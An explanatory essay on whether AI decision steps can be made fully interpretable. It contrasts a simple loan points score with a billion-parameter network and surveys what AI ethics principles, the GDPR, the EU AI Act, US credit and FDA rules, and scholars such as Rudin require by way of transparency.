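# The "glass box" ideal in AI governance: can every decision step of a model be made interpretable?

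## What "glass box" means and what counts as a decision step

In AI governance, a glass box is an AI model that reaches decisions in a way people can see and understand. Its opposite is a black box, a model that takes in data and returns a result but whose workings are hidden or incomprehensible. Under the glass-box ideal, models that make or shape important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or parole, should be glass boxes. In the ideal's strongest form, a person should be able to follow every step from the data to the decision.

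Mittelstadt notes in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that transparency is among the principles AI ethics frameworks cite most often. But transparency can mean much less than making a model's steps readable. "Every step" can also mean several things, some easy to provide and some perhaps impossible, and the difficulty depends a lot on the size of the model.

### One applicant, two systems

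Suppose a lender uses a points score to decide on loans (the numbers are invented). An applicant gets 30 points for having no late payments in the past two years, 15 for one, and 0 for more than one. Debts below 30% of income add 25 points, debts from 30% to 50% add 10, and higher debts add 0. An average account age above seven years adds 20 points, two to seven years adds 10, and less than two years adds 0. The lender approves applicants who score 50 points or more.

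An applicant with one late payment, debts at 28% of her income and accounts that are four years old on average gets 15 + 25 + 10 = 50 points, and the lender approves the loan. Anyone who has the sheet can redo the sum and see how narrow the decision was. Either a second late payment or debts at 31% of her income would have left her with 35 points and a refusal. If she thinks the 30% cut-off for debts is arbitrary, she can object to that specific rule.

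Real credit scoring is close to this. FICO, the American credit-score company, trains its models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that the company's technical report gives interpretability as a reason for this choice, and that the inputs include bands for average account age, debt ratio and number of late payments.

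A computer can also learn such tables from data. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, a software package from Microsoft, describe a model of the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is one input (say, the debt ratio), $f_j$ is a table that gives that input's contribution, $\beta_0$ is a starting value, and $g$ is a fixed function that links the total to the expected outcome $E[y]$, for instance the probability of repayment. To make a prediction the program looks up one number per input, adds the numbers and converts the total. The lender's sheet has nearly the same form, with three tables of three rows each and a cut-off at the end. The model can also include tables for pairs of inputs, which improves its accuracy. Nori and colleagues consider the result still intelligible, though a table for two inputs with ten bands each already has a hundred cells.

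A neural network that replaces the sheet might have one billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small for a current language model. The network turns its input into a list of numbers. Its first layer multiplies them by parameters, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same to the results. The last layer produces a score for each possible output. In a language model, the possible outputs are tokens (words or pieces of words) that might come next.

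The parameters start at random values, and a training program adjusts them. It feeds the network an example, such as a stretch of text with the next token held back, and measures how wrong the output was. It calculates, for every parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and shifts all of them a little in the better direction. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Engineers write the layout of the network, the measure of error and the updating procedure, but they don't choose the parameter values or write rules like "subtract 15 points for a second late payment". If training produces something equivalent to such a rule, it has no label and may be spread over thousands of parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, says that people specify how models learn,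 but not what they learn. It uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

A model with a billion parameters performs roughly two billion operations to produce one output token, assuming one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need about 63 years for one token and more than six thousand years for an answer of a hundred tokens. Anyone who has the parameters could print all of this arithmetic. But a line of the printout might read "0.0173 × −1.204 = −0.0208", and neither of the numbers being multiplied would necessarily stand for income, lateness or anything else a reader would recognise.

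### Secrecy and complexity

The lender could disclose that its network exists, what data went into it, how it performed in tests, and even all billion parameters. This is transparency, meaning openness about an AI system, which may or may not include its internal workings. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how the model turns inputs into outputs, and publishing a billion numbers adds little to it. Explainability is the capacity to give a person reasons for an output, whether or not anyone understands the model. For example, a separate program might tell an applicant after a refusal that the debt ratio weighed most. Someone would still have to check whether that explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the refusal.

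Mittelstadt warns that the field has no agreed definitions. He keeps "transparency" for questions about how people design, test and govern a system. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the British public sector, applies the word both to the process of building a system and to its decisions. Lipton uses it to mean understanding a model's mechanism, which is close to what others call interpretability. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses "interpretability" for how a model functions internally and "explainability" for why it made a particular decision. A rule that requires "transparency" could therefore mean an entry in a public register or a readable model.

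A loan officer's decision illustrates these distinctions. She can give reasons for refusing a loan, but those reasons do not reveal the procedure her brain carried out. Lipton remarks that human decisions can be explained after the fact even though human brains are black boxes.

"Black box" also has two meanings. *The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's definition, which covers both systems whose data or algorithms the affected person cannot access and systems too complex to reduce to rules that person could understand. A court order could solve the first problem by making a lender disclose a secret points score, but it would not help with a complex network whose parameters are already public.

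Auditors' vocabulary can blur the difference between secrecy and complexity. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses "black-box access" to mean that an auditor can submit inputs and study outputs, "grey-box access" to mean that the auditor also has a limited view of the inner workings, and "white-box access" to mean full access to the system. Full access removes the secrecy but not the complexity, so a large network is still not a glass box to an auditor with white-box access. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) places the boundary between glass-box and black-box systems on a spectrum, along which inspection by experts becomes infeasible as models grow.

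### Three readings of "every step"

Lipton distinguished three properties that people might mean when they call a model transparent. A model has simulatability if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the output in a reasonable time. It has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a branch of a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions, might read "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The third property, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. Training provably converges to a unique solution for linear models, but Lipton wrote in 2016 that there was no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

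Some later work has changed the meaning of that last term. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) draws on Lipton's scheme but takes algorithmic transparency to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. That is a different property, and a network with published parameters has it. With this newer sense in place of the original, the scheme yields three readings of the demand that every decision step be interpretable:

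- Each operation is visible. A step is a single piece of arithmetic, and it is enough that someone with access can inspect it. The points score passes, and so does the billion-parameter network once its owner opens it up.
- Each intermediate quantity has a meaning. A step is a number that stands for something, as "25 points for low debt" does. The numbers inside a neural network come without such meanings. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for them, in patterns of activity that they call features and in connected parts that they call circuits, so how far a given network meets this reading is a question for experiment.
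- A person can follow the whole. A step is a stage of reasoning that someone can grasp together with all the others. The score passes easily. The network, taken operation by operation, fails.

Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective but suggests that, given the limits of human cognition, the ambiguity spans only several orders of magnitude. The lender's sheet takes about six operations (three look-ups, two additions and a comparison), while the network takes two billion for a single token. That is more than eight orders of magnitude more, so the network fails the test even on a generous reading of "reasonable time".

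A person might be able to follow a shorter account of the same computation, with ten stages instead of two billion, but the account would have to be true. A language model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer, looks like such an account. However, the network produces that text by the same arithmetic, one token at a time, so the text may not accurately describe the computation even if it is readable.

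The readings of "glass box" do not seem to form a strict hierarchy. Some models seem to be simulatable without being decomposable, although *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treats every simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. If the lender's three inputs are relabelled "variable 1", "variable 2" and "variable 3", a clerk can still do the sum in seconds without knowing what the inputs represent. Lipton says that anonymous or heavily engineered inputs rule out decomposability. Conversely, a score with 50,000 clearly labelled rows has meaningful parts, but it is not simulatable because nobody could hold all of it in mind.

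Even a plainly labeled weight can mislead, because its meaning depends on the model's other inputs. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. A reader who sees only a positive weight could conclude that vaccines cause flu.

"The whole" is also ambiguous. A decision tree 20 yes-or-no questions deep can have more than a million endpoints ($2^{20}$ = 1,048,576). Anyone can follow the 20 questions that decide one applicant's case, but no one could understand the full set of rules. Mittelstadt describes this as the difference between local interpretability, which concerns a single output, and global interpretability, which concerns the model in general. Local interpretability may be enough for the applicant, but a regulator who wants to know whether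 the lender treats two groups differently probably needs more.

Models are commonly sorted by family, but this is only a shorthand for how interpretable they are. Ramachandram and colleagues class decision trees and linear regression as glass-box models and neural networks as black boxes. This classification works when the trees are small and the inputs have names. Lipton argues that no family is inherently interpretable, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

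### From classrooms to courtrooms

The phrase "glass box" is older than the debate about AI. In *The Computer "Glass Box"*, Peelle (1977) proposed teaching with programs of about ten lines, which students would read, predict, run and then alter. In *The black box inside the glass box*, du Boulay, O'Shea and Monk (1981) wanted to show beginners an idealised machine with few parts, and to let them watch selected parts at work. Interface designers took up their phrase. *Satisfying User Needs Through a Combination of Interface Design Techniques* (Bladh and Hook, 1995) described a help system that hid its low-level mechanisms (the black box) and gave users some insight into how it operated (the glass box around it).

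*Glass-Box Analysis for Computer Systems* (2025) instead traces the term to software testing, where the glass-box approach uses a system's internal structure. Both histories may be right, since the metaphor is an obvious one. *A Verification Framework for Component-Based Modeling and Simulation* (2023) uses the term more narrowly, for a software component that its user can look into but not modify.

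In machine learning, Nori and colleagues used "glassbox" for models designed to be interpretable, such as linear models and rule lists. Garrett and Rudin, a law professor and a computer scientist at Duke University, later used the term in law. They define glass-box AI as AI that its designers make fully interpretable to people, and argue for a right to it in criminal cases.

The scope of the idea changed over time. Peelle wanted the entire program to be visible, but the program was ten lines long. Du Boulay's group and the Swedish designers had larger systems and chose which parts to show. Demanding that a large learned model be completely readable applies Peelle's standard at a scale where the later designers showed only selected parts.

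One use of "glass box" does not require readable internals. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that checks only a system's inputs and outputs. In the interpretation stage, the people concerned turn a value into explicit norms, and then into requirements on inputs and outputs. For example, a bank that wants its mortgage decisions to be fair might agree that a mortgage is affordable, and that the customer should get it, if the monthly payments stay below 30% of expected income. It might also agree that customers in the same five-year age bracket, with incomes within 100 dollars a month of each other, should get the same decision on similar loans. To protect privacy, the bank may ask only for information the customer already gives the tax agency. In the observation stage, a monitor checks the system's inputs and outputs against these requirements,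 so the system can be a neural network whose internals nobody has interpreted.

Both the standard and the conduct are visible here, so a network that fails the second and third readings of "every step" can still be caught breaking the 30% rule. Aler Tubella and colleagues admit that comparing each decision with all earlier ones is very inefficient, and that a cap on interest at 1.5 times the central bank's rate becomes very hard to maintain when that rate falls to zero. They also write that the method can "guarantee" adherence to a value as long as inputs and outputs stay inside the box, but this holds only for the decisions the monitor has checked, and only if the norms capture the value.

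Testing before launch cannot fill the gap. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020) explains that observed inputs and outputs are compatible with every system that could have produced them, so such tests can never show that a behaviour is absent. A bank could run ten thousand trial applications without a breach and still have one on the first day of business. A monitor on live decisions would catch that breach when it happened and could show the applicant which norm the refusal broke, but not what in the network had produced the refusal.

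## What AI principles and laws ask to be made visible

Governments, companies, universities and campaign groups have written hundreds of documents on how people should build and use AI. Most are voluntary principles, and a few are laws that give someone a claim against a bank or a public office. The great majority call for transparency. Supporters of the glass-box ideal can cite this agreement, but it is mostly agreement on the word, and very few of the documents call for a model whose every step a person can follow. The laws require less than some of the voluntary principles call for.

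### What the counts measured

The best-known count of principles in AI ethics guidelines comes from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), who reviewed 84 documents, including 19 from private companies and 18 from government agencies. They coded the wording, grouped the codes into eleven principles and counted the documents in which each principle appeared. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents (87%), followed by justice and fairness in 68. No principle appeared in all 84.

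The count of 73 combines eight codes: transparency, explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and "showing". A company that promises to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot would count as much as a professional society that wants interpretable models. Jobin and colleagues reported that guidelines differed greatly on what developers should disclose. Suggestions included source code, the use of data, the evidence for using AI at all, the system's limitations, who is responsible for it and how much money has been invested in AI. A developer could disclose all of this about a neural network that nobody understands. One guideline suggested ensuring that AI meets public expectations instead of requiring that people understand it.

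Two other reviews, both summarised in *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), rank transparency fourth rather than first. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared a small set of guidelines and found transparency in 68%, behind accountability, privacy and justice at 77% each. (*Worldwide AI ethics* puts the sample at 21 documents, but the percentages only work for 22.) *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) found "transparency and explainability" in 94% of 36 documents, behind fairness at 100% and privacy and accountability at 97% each. The reviewers chose different documents and drew the categories differently, so the ranking probably doesn't mean much.

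Corrêa and colleagues also made a larger count, covering 200 documents in five languages from 37 countries. They started from two public collections of guidelines, removed duplicates and searched the web for more. Team members each read and coded a share of the documents, one person reviewed all the coding, and the team settled doubtful cases together. They identified 17 principles, one of which combines transparency, explainability and auditability and covers openness about organisations as well as algorithms.

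Researchers who reviewed AI ethics documents found that transparency was not among the ten most-cited principles in 2014 but had become the dominant topic by 2018. They associate the 2018 peak with explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability, but the transparency category seems to me too broad to support that, because it would also include a promise to publish an annual audit. The sample is also getting old. The documents date from 2014 to 2022, according to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*, and almost two-thirds appeared from 2017 to 2019, before language models were in wide use.

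A count also doesn't show how much a document says or how strongly it says it. The eight healthcare guidelines in *AI Through Ethical Lenses* ranged from 2 to 114 pages, but each would count once. Of Corrêa and colleagues' 200 documents, 98% contained guidelines without legal force, while only 4.5% proposed stricter regulation. The Atlantic Council's *Getting from commitment to content in AI and data ethics* (2021) treats making a general commitment specific as a separate task, and uses informed consent in medicine as its example. The principle "respect patients" became useful to doctors once someone had worked out what patients must be told and must agree to. For AI transparency, the equivalent task is to specify what should be visible, to whom, and for which systems.

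### Which systems the documents are about

Only 111 of the 200 documents tried to define the technology they were discussing. Researchers have the same habit. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* sorts systems into five classes:

- hand-coded systems, whose rules people write
- glass-box systems, whose rules come from data but remain open to inspection
- black-box systems, which even experts cannot meaningfully inspect
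- general-purpose systems such as large language models
- agentic systems, which pursue goals over many steps.

The study then checked whether influential papers on AI in government make clear which class they mean. It took the most-cited papers of each year from 2019 to 2025 in two groups of journals and kept 91 after screening. A language model drafted a list of each paper's main claims. Human coders then read each paper in full, corrected the list and made all the judgments about system types.

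Fifty of the 91 papers (55%) gave too little detail to place the system they studied. In 31%, the introduction referred to a different kind of system from the one studied, in a way that mattered for the argument, and 41% drew at least one conclusion that went beyond their evidence. A second coder rechecked the flagged claims and could remove flags but not add any, so the true rates may well be higher. However, the second coder knew that the first had found a fault, and the team did not measure how often two coders working independently would agree.

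What a transparency duty would achieve depends on the kind of system it covers. Florida's benefits platform, ACCESS, runs on rules that people wrote, so officials can disclose its logic by disclosing the rules. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores the risk of child abuse or neglect in a Pennsylvania county, is a logistic regression, so an auditor can read its coefficients. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told businesses that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, ran on outside companies' language models. A right to inspect "the logic of the AI" would mean something different in each case, and legislators cannot tell which case a paper is about if it says only "AI".

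### Four things a duty can require

A duty under the heading of transparency can require:

- notice, so that a person knows AI is in use
- documents about the system, such as its purpose, training data, test results and known limits
- reasons for one decision, such as the facts that led to a refusal
- understanding of the internals, so that someone can say what the model's parts do and how they combine.

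A duty to give notice requires no interpretability, and a duty to provide documents requires good record-keeping. Only a requirement to understand the model's internals directly calls for the interpretability that large networks lack. Someone can give reasons for a decision without looking inside the model, but false reasons are of little use. A duty to give reasons may therefore depend on interpretability indirectly, because the reasons need to be checked.

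### The voluntary principles

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They are not legally binding. Under the principle on transparency and explainability, those who build and run AI should provide information that fits the context and the state of the art. People should know when they are dealing with AI and have a general understanding of what it can do. "Where feasible and useful", they should also get plain information about the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output. People harmed by an output should be able to challenge it. A developer who can't supply the logic of a large network could argue that doing so isn't feasible.

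The European Commission's expert group on AI made "explicability" one of the four ethical principles in its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The principle calls for organisations to be open about their processes and about a system's purpose and abilities, and to explain decisions "to the extent possible". The group conceded that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced an output or which inputs combined to produce it. For such black boxes, it suggested traceability, auditability and clear communication about what the system can do. It also tied the required degree of explicability to the stakes, which are much higher when a system assesses whether to release a prisoner on parole than when it recommends a purchase. The group thus in effect rejected the idea that every model must be a glass box.

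UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) comes much closer to the ideal. It says people should know when AI has informed a decision about them and should be able to request an explanation. It also extends explainability to how "each algorithmic building block" works and contributes to the result. Read literally, this requires every intermediate quantity to have a meaning, and a newly trained billion-parameter network does not meet that requirement. But the same passage treats understandable outcomes and sub-processes as an aim to pursue as the context allows, and UNESCO accepts that this aim may conflict with privacy, safety and security. The recommendation does not bind companies, and a state that falls short of it faces no penalty.

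In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It separates three ideas that other documents treat as one. Transparency is about what happened in a system, explainability is about how the system reached a decision, and interpretability is about what the output means to its user. NIST uses "explainability" for a representation of the underlying mechanisms. Ramachandram and colleagues use the terms in roughly the opposite way, reserving "interpretability" for a model's inner workings. A company that adopts the framework should explain, validate and document its model, but NIST doesn't say that the representation has to include every mechanism, so a simple diagram might be enough.

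### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 2018. Article 22 protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, including when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, but in these two cases the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people ask whether such decision-making took place and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with its significance and likely consequences.

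For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this gave people a right to have a particular decision explained. The word "explanation" appears only in the recitals, the regulation's introductory part, which guides interpretation but creates no rights by itself. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*, argued that people could claim only general information about how a system works. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that information about a system's logic is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision.

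The EU Court of Justice largely settled the matter in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment had found her finances too weak. The credit agency refused to explain the assessment in any detail, citing trade secrets. The Court held that Article 15 gives a right to an explanation. The company responsible for the assessment must describe, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result.

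The Court held that the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. A company does not meet the duty by handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise or intelligible enough. The EU's highest court has therefore considered a complete list of steps, which is very like the strong form of the glass-box ideal, and found it unhelpful to the person entitled to the explanation.

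The judgment still requires companies that use opaque models to explain their decisions, however complex the operations are. The explanation must give the principles "actually applied", so a plausible but false account doesn't qualify. If a company claims that trade secrets are at stake, it has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests. The authority or court may therefore see more of the system than the customer does. The Court did not say how a company should identify the "principles" of a network with a billion learned parameters, so that question remains open for lenders that use one.

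The EU's AI Act (2024) adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Most of the article concerns the instructions for use, which cover accuracy, known risks, suitable input data and, where applicable, any features that help explain the output. Article 13 seems to require the kind of understanding a doctor has of a blood test, which she can interpret without knowing the chemistry if the laboratory gives her the normal range and the error rate.

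Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision that significantly affects her and is based on a high-risk system's output. The organisation must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This goes beyond the GDPR in one respect, since it also covers cases in which a human made the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

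These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from the postponed requirements, but it depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so a customer will probably struggle to use it before December 2027. Until then, customers will have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

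### Credit and medicine in the United States

In 1976, the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and Regulation B sets out the details. A lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must be the principal ones and must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, but it does require the lender to disclose a true reason even if the applicant may not see its relevance.

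Regulation B has no exemption for complicated models. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained in a 2022 circular that a lender must state the specific reasons for a refusal even if its algorithm is too opaque for the lender to identify them. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but that did not change the duty, which comes from the statute and the regulation.

Opacity has a different consequence under American medical rules, where it can subject software to regulation as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals. One condition is that the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026,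 recommends a plain-language account of the software's logic or methods, the data behind it and the results of validation, so good documentation can do much to satisfy the condition. A developer that can't meet the condition may still sell the product, but has to take it through device regulation, as the makers of many neural networks that read medical images have done.

In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles on transparency for those devices. The principles define transparency as clear communication about a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The regulators evidently expected that the logic would sometimes be unavailable, and under their definition a device can still count as transparent without it.

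### One refusal under both sets of rules

The lender's points score from the earlier example shows how these duties differ. Suppose the applicant has two late payments instead of one, so she scores 35 points when the lender requires 50.

Regulation B requires the lender to identify the principal reasons. In one method given in the commentary, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who just passed, then reports the factors on which she fell furthest short. The example below uses invented averages.

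| Factor | Her points | Average of applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Late payments | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Debts | 25 | 14 | none |
| Age of accounts | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 35 | 50 | 15 |

The notice would list late payments first and might add the length of her credit history. It would not have to contain any numbers. If the lender used a report from a credit bureau, other federal rules entitle her to more information, including any credit score that contributed to the refusal.

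In Vienna, the same woman would have different rights if no human had a real part in the decision. The lender should already have told her about the automated decision-making when it collected her data. On request, it must explain how it used those data. It could tell her that it scored late payments, debts and account age, and that with one late payment instead of two she would have scored 50 points and received the loan. She could also ask a loan officer to review the case, for instance because one of the late payments was the bank's mistake.

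The two explanations can differ. The American notice might list the age of her accounts, on which she fell slightly short. But even with the oldest accounts on the scale, she would have scored 0 + 25 + 20 = 45 points and been refused. A factor can be a true reason for a decision even if changing it would not have reversed the decision. The European answer is better if she wants to know what to do next, while the American one lists more of what counted against her.

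If the lender replaces the sheet with a billion-parameter network, it can still easily produce the explanation that European law asks for. It changes "two late payments" to "one" in the applicant's file, runs the network again and reports the result. The lender doesn't have to interpret any parameters, and the statement is exactly true of that network and that altered file. But it has to alter the file carefully. If the file also records the months since her last late payment, changing only one of the two entries may describe a person who could not exist. A single altered file also reveals little about the "principles" that the Court of Justice had in mind, so a lender would be wise to report several.

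The American notice becomes harder to write because the network has no separate points for each factor that the lender could subtract from an average. The lender needs a separate method, known as feature attribution, to divide the score among the inputs, and two such methods may rank the inputs differently. Regulation B accepts methods of selecting reasons other than those in its commentary if they give substantially similar results. But it requires the actual reasons, and the lender has to be able to defend its claim that late payments mattered most.

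### Which duties depend on readable steps

The table sorts the duties by what each one requires. "Reasons" means reasons for one decision, and "internals" means an understanding of how the model's parts produce the output.

| Duty | Force in October 2026 | What it needs | If nobody can follow the model's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD transparency principle | Voluntary | Notice, documents, reasons where feasible | Still possible to meet |
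| EU expert group's explicability | Voluntary | Documents, reasons to the extent possible | Still possible, through audits and traceability |
| UNESCO on explainability | Voluntary | Notice, reasons, internals as an aim | The aim for each building block fails |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Documents, some account of internals | Possible only with a simplified account |
| GDPR Article 15 | Binding | Notice, reasons | Still possible if the reasons are true |
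| GDPR Article 22, right to contest | Binding | Human review, reasons | Still possible, though the reviewer has less to go on |
| AI Act Article 13 | From December 2027 for credit scoring | Documents, help with interpreting outputs | Still possible |
| AI Act Article 86 | Probably no practical use before December 2027 | Reasons, the system's role in the decision | Still possible if the reasons are true |
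| Regulation B | Binding | Reasons | Fails if the lender cannot identify the actual reasons |
| FDA's exemption for decision support | Binding condition for the exemption | Documents, the basis of a recommendation | The exemption may be lost, but not access to the market |
| FDA's transparency principles | Voluntary | Documents, logic when available | Still possible to meet |

None of the binding duties in the table requires that a person be able to follow every step of a model's decision. UNESCO's text comes closest, but it is voluntary and treats this as an aim. Newer laws on safety disclosure by developers of the most powerful models also mostly require documents. A lawmaker who wanted a glass box in the strong sense would have to write a new duty, as Garrett and Rudin propose for criminal cases.

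The duties to give reasons are more demanding than the table may suggest. Regulation B and the GDPR both require a true account of what the system did with a person's data. For the points score, anyone can check that account by hand. For the network, the lender depends on reruns and attribution methods, and the applicant has no way to repeat the work. If those methods turned out to be unreliable, a lender could send thousands of notices and unknowingly break the law in many of them. In practice, it would then have to choose between a better explanation method and a simpler model. Either would be acceptable under Regulation B, which does not prescribe how the lender arrives at the truth.

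## Arguments over whether accountable decisions need readable steps

Current law mostly requires true reasons rather than readable models. Some scholars want more than that when a decision can cost someone their liberty, job or income. Their arguments differ in detail, but most follow roughly this pattern:

1. People must be able to check and contest decisions that seriously affect someone.
2. To do so, they need to know what actually produced the decision.
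3. If a complex model produced it, a separate explanation may be wrong, and nobody can be sure when. A readable model is its own explanation.
4. For many of these decisions, a readable model would be just as accurate.
5. So organisations should use readable models for them.

The fourth premise is an empirical claim, which accuracy tests can settle for particular kinds of data. Most of the philosophical objections are to the second and third premises.

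### Rudin's proposal

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes a mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, "no black box should be deployed" if an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in those circumstances could count as false advertising. Companies that charge for each prediction would lose money, so she suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public.

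The mandate doesn't require anyone to give up accuracy, so the view that accuracy matters more than explanation is not an objection to it. If two models are equally accurate, even a small benefit from readability is enough reason to choose the readable one. But someone has to find out whether an equally accurate interpretable model exists, and a vendor that had never tried to build one could truthfully say it knew of none. Rudin's second, weaker proposal would help by requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. If the black box were 81% accurate and an interpretable model 80%, a court could decide whether the extra point was worth having.

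A legislator would also have to define "interpretable", and Rudin says no all-purpose definition is possible. She places models on a spectrum, from those in which people understand how all the inputs work together to those that only guarantee, for example, that the output rises when a certain input rises. Garrett and Rudin also accept some neural networks that recognise a bird by matching its wing to a wing in a training photograph. One intermediate quantity in such a network measures similarity to that wing, but nobody could work through all the arithmetic. The mandate therefore seems to require only that intermediate quantities have meanings, which is the second reading of "every step". A short rule list would also satisfy the third reading, that a person can follow the whole model.

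Rudin argues against explaining black boxes on the grounds that an explanation can't be perfectly faithful, since a perfect copy would make the original model unnecessary. An explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and its users don't know when. Even close agreement doesn't show that the two models work in the same way. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race. An explanation model that used race could reproduce most of the predictions, giving a man's being black as the reason for his high-risk rating even though the original model never used his race.

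This is a good argument against explanations that try to copy a whole model. It is weaker against a narrow statement about one case, such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified", which a lender can check by running the model again. Rudin replies that the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person. For example, one applicant could pay off $1,000 tomorrow, while another would find it easier to wait a year.

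She also argues that complicated models invite clerical mistakes. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each input, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error ($1 - 0.99^{130}$), compared with 3% for a form with three inputs. However, this is an argument for using fewer inputs, because a readable points sheet with 130 rows would have the same problem.

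### The right to a glass box

Garrett and Rudin argue that the government should have to justify any departure from glass-box AI in criminal cases. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Dangers of AI in the Courtroom*, they want legislation that requires the police to use glass-box AI in investigations, but they concede that the government may sometimes have a compelling case for a black box, for example in national security.

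Garrett and Rudin base the right on protections that American defendants already have. Prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, including evidence that undermines a prosecution witness. Defendants can confront the witnesses against them and have a right to effective counsel. Garrett and Rudin argue that these rights achieve little when an expert presents the output of software that nobody can interpret, because the expert can't tell the defence lawyer which factors produced the result.

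Garrett and Rudin go too far in claiming that the defence will have no evidence to challenge the result unless the system is a glass box. A high error rate is such evidence, and court-ordered reviews of source code have exposed faults in forensic software. Garrett and Rudin value those reviews, but point out that they don't show the defence how a system reached its conclusion in a particular case. They also accept that due process is less demanding in investigations, bail hearings and sentencing, but want glass boxes there too because they see so little justification for anything else. At those stages the argument depends heavily on the fourth premise. If a black box were clearly better at recognising faces, for instance, the police would have a justification for using it.

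Garrett has since extended the argument to other government decisions. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking life, liberty or property without due process, which includes meaningful notice and an opportunity to respond. In *Technological Due Process*, law professor Danielle Citron had earlier examined whether automated government decisions met these two requirements. Garrett, quoted in Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026), says, "A black box system offers no notice." He wants systems that reveal the factors and weights behind their predictions.

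Suppose an agency stops a man's disability benefit because its records credit him with the wages of someone with the same name. If the letter says only that the system found him ineligible, he has nothing to respond to. If it says that the agency counted $1,400 a month from a certain employer, he can show that he never worked there. He needs to know the decisive factor and the value the agency used, not the rest of the model. An agency with a black box could perhaps find that factor by rerunning his case, so Garrett's claim seems too strong. But the man would have to trust the agency's account of its own system, whereas he or his lawyer could check that account against a readable rule.

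### Explanations for people who have to act

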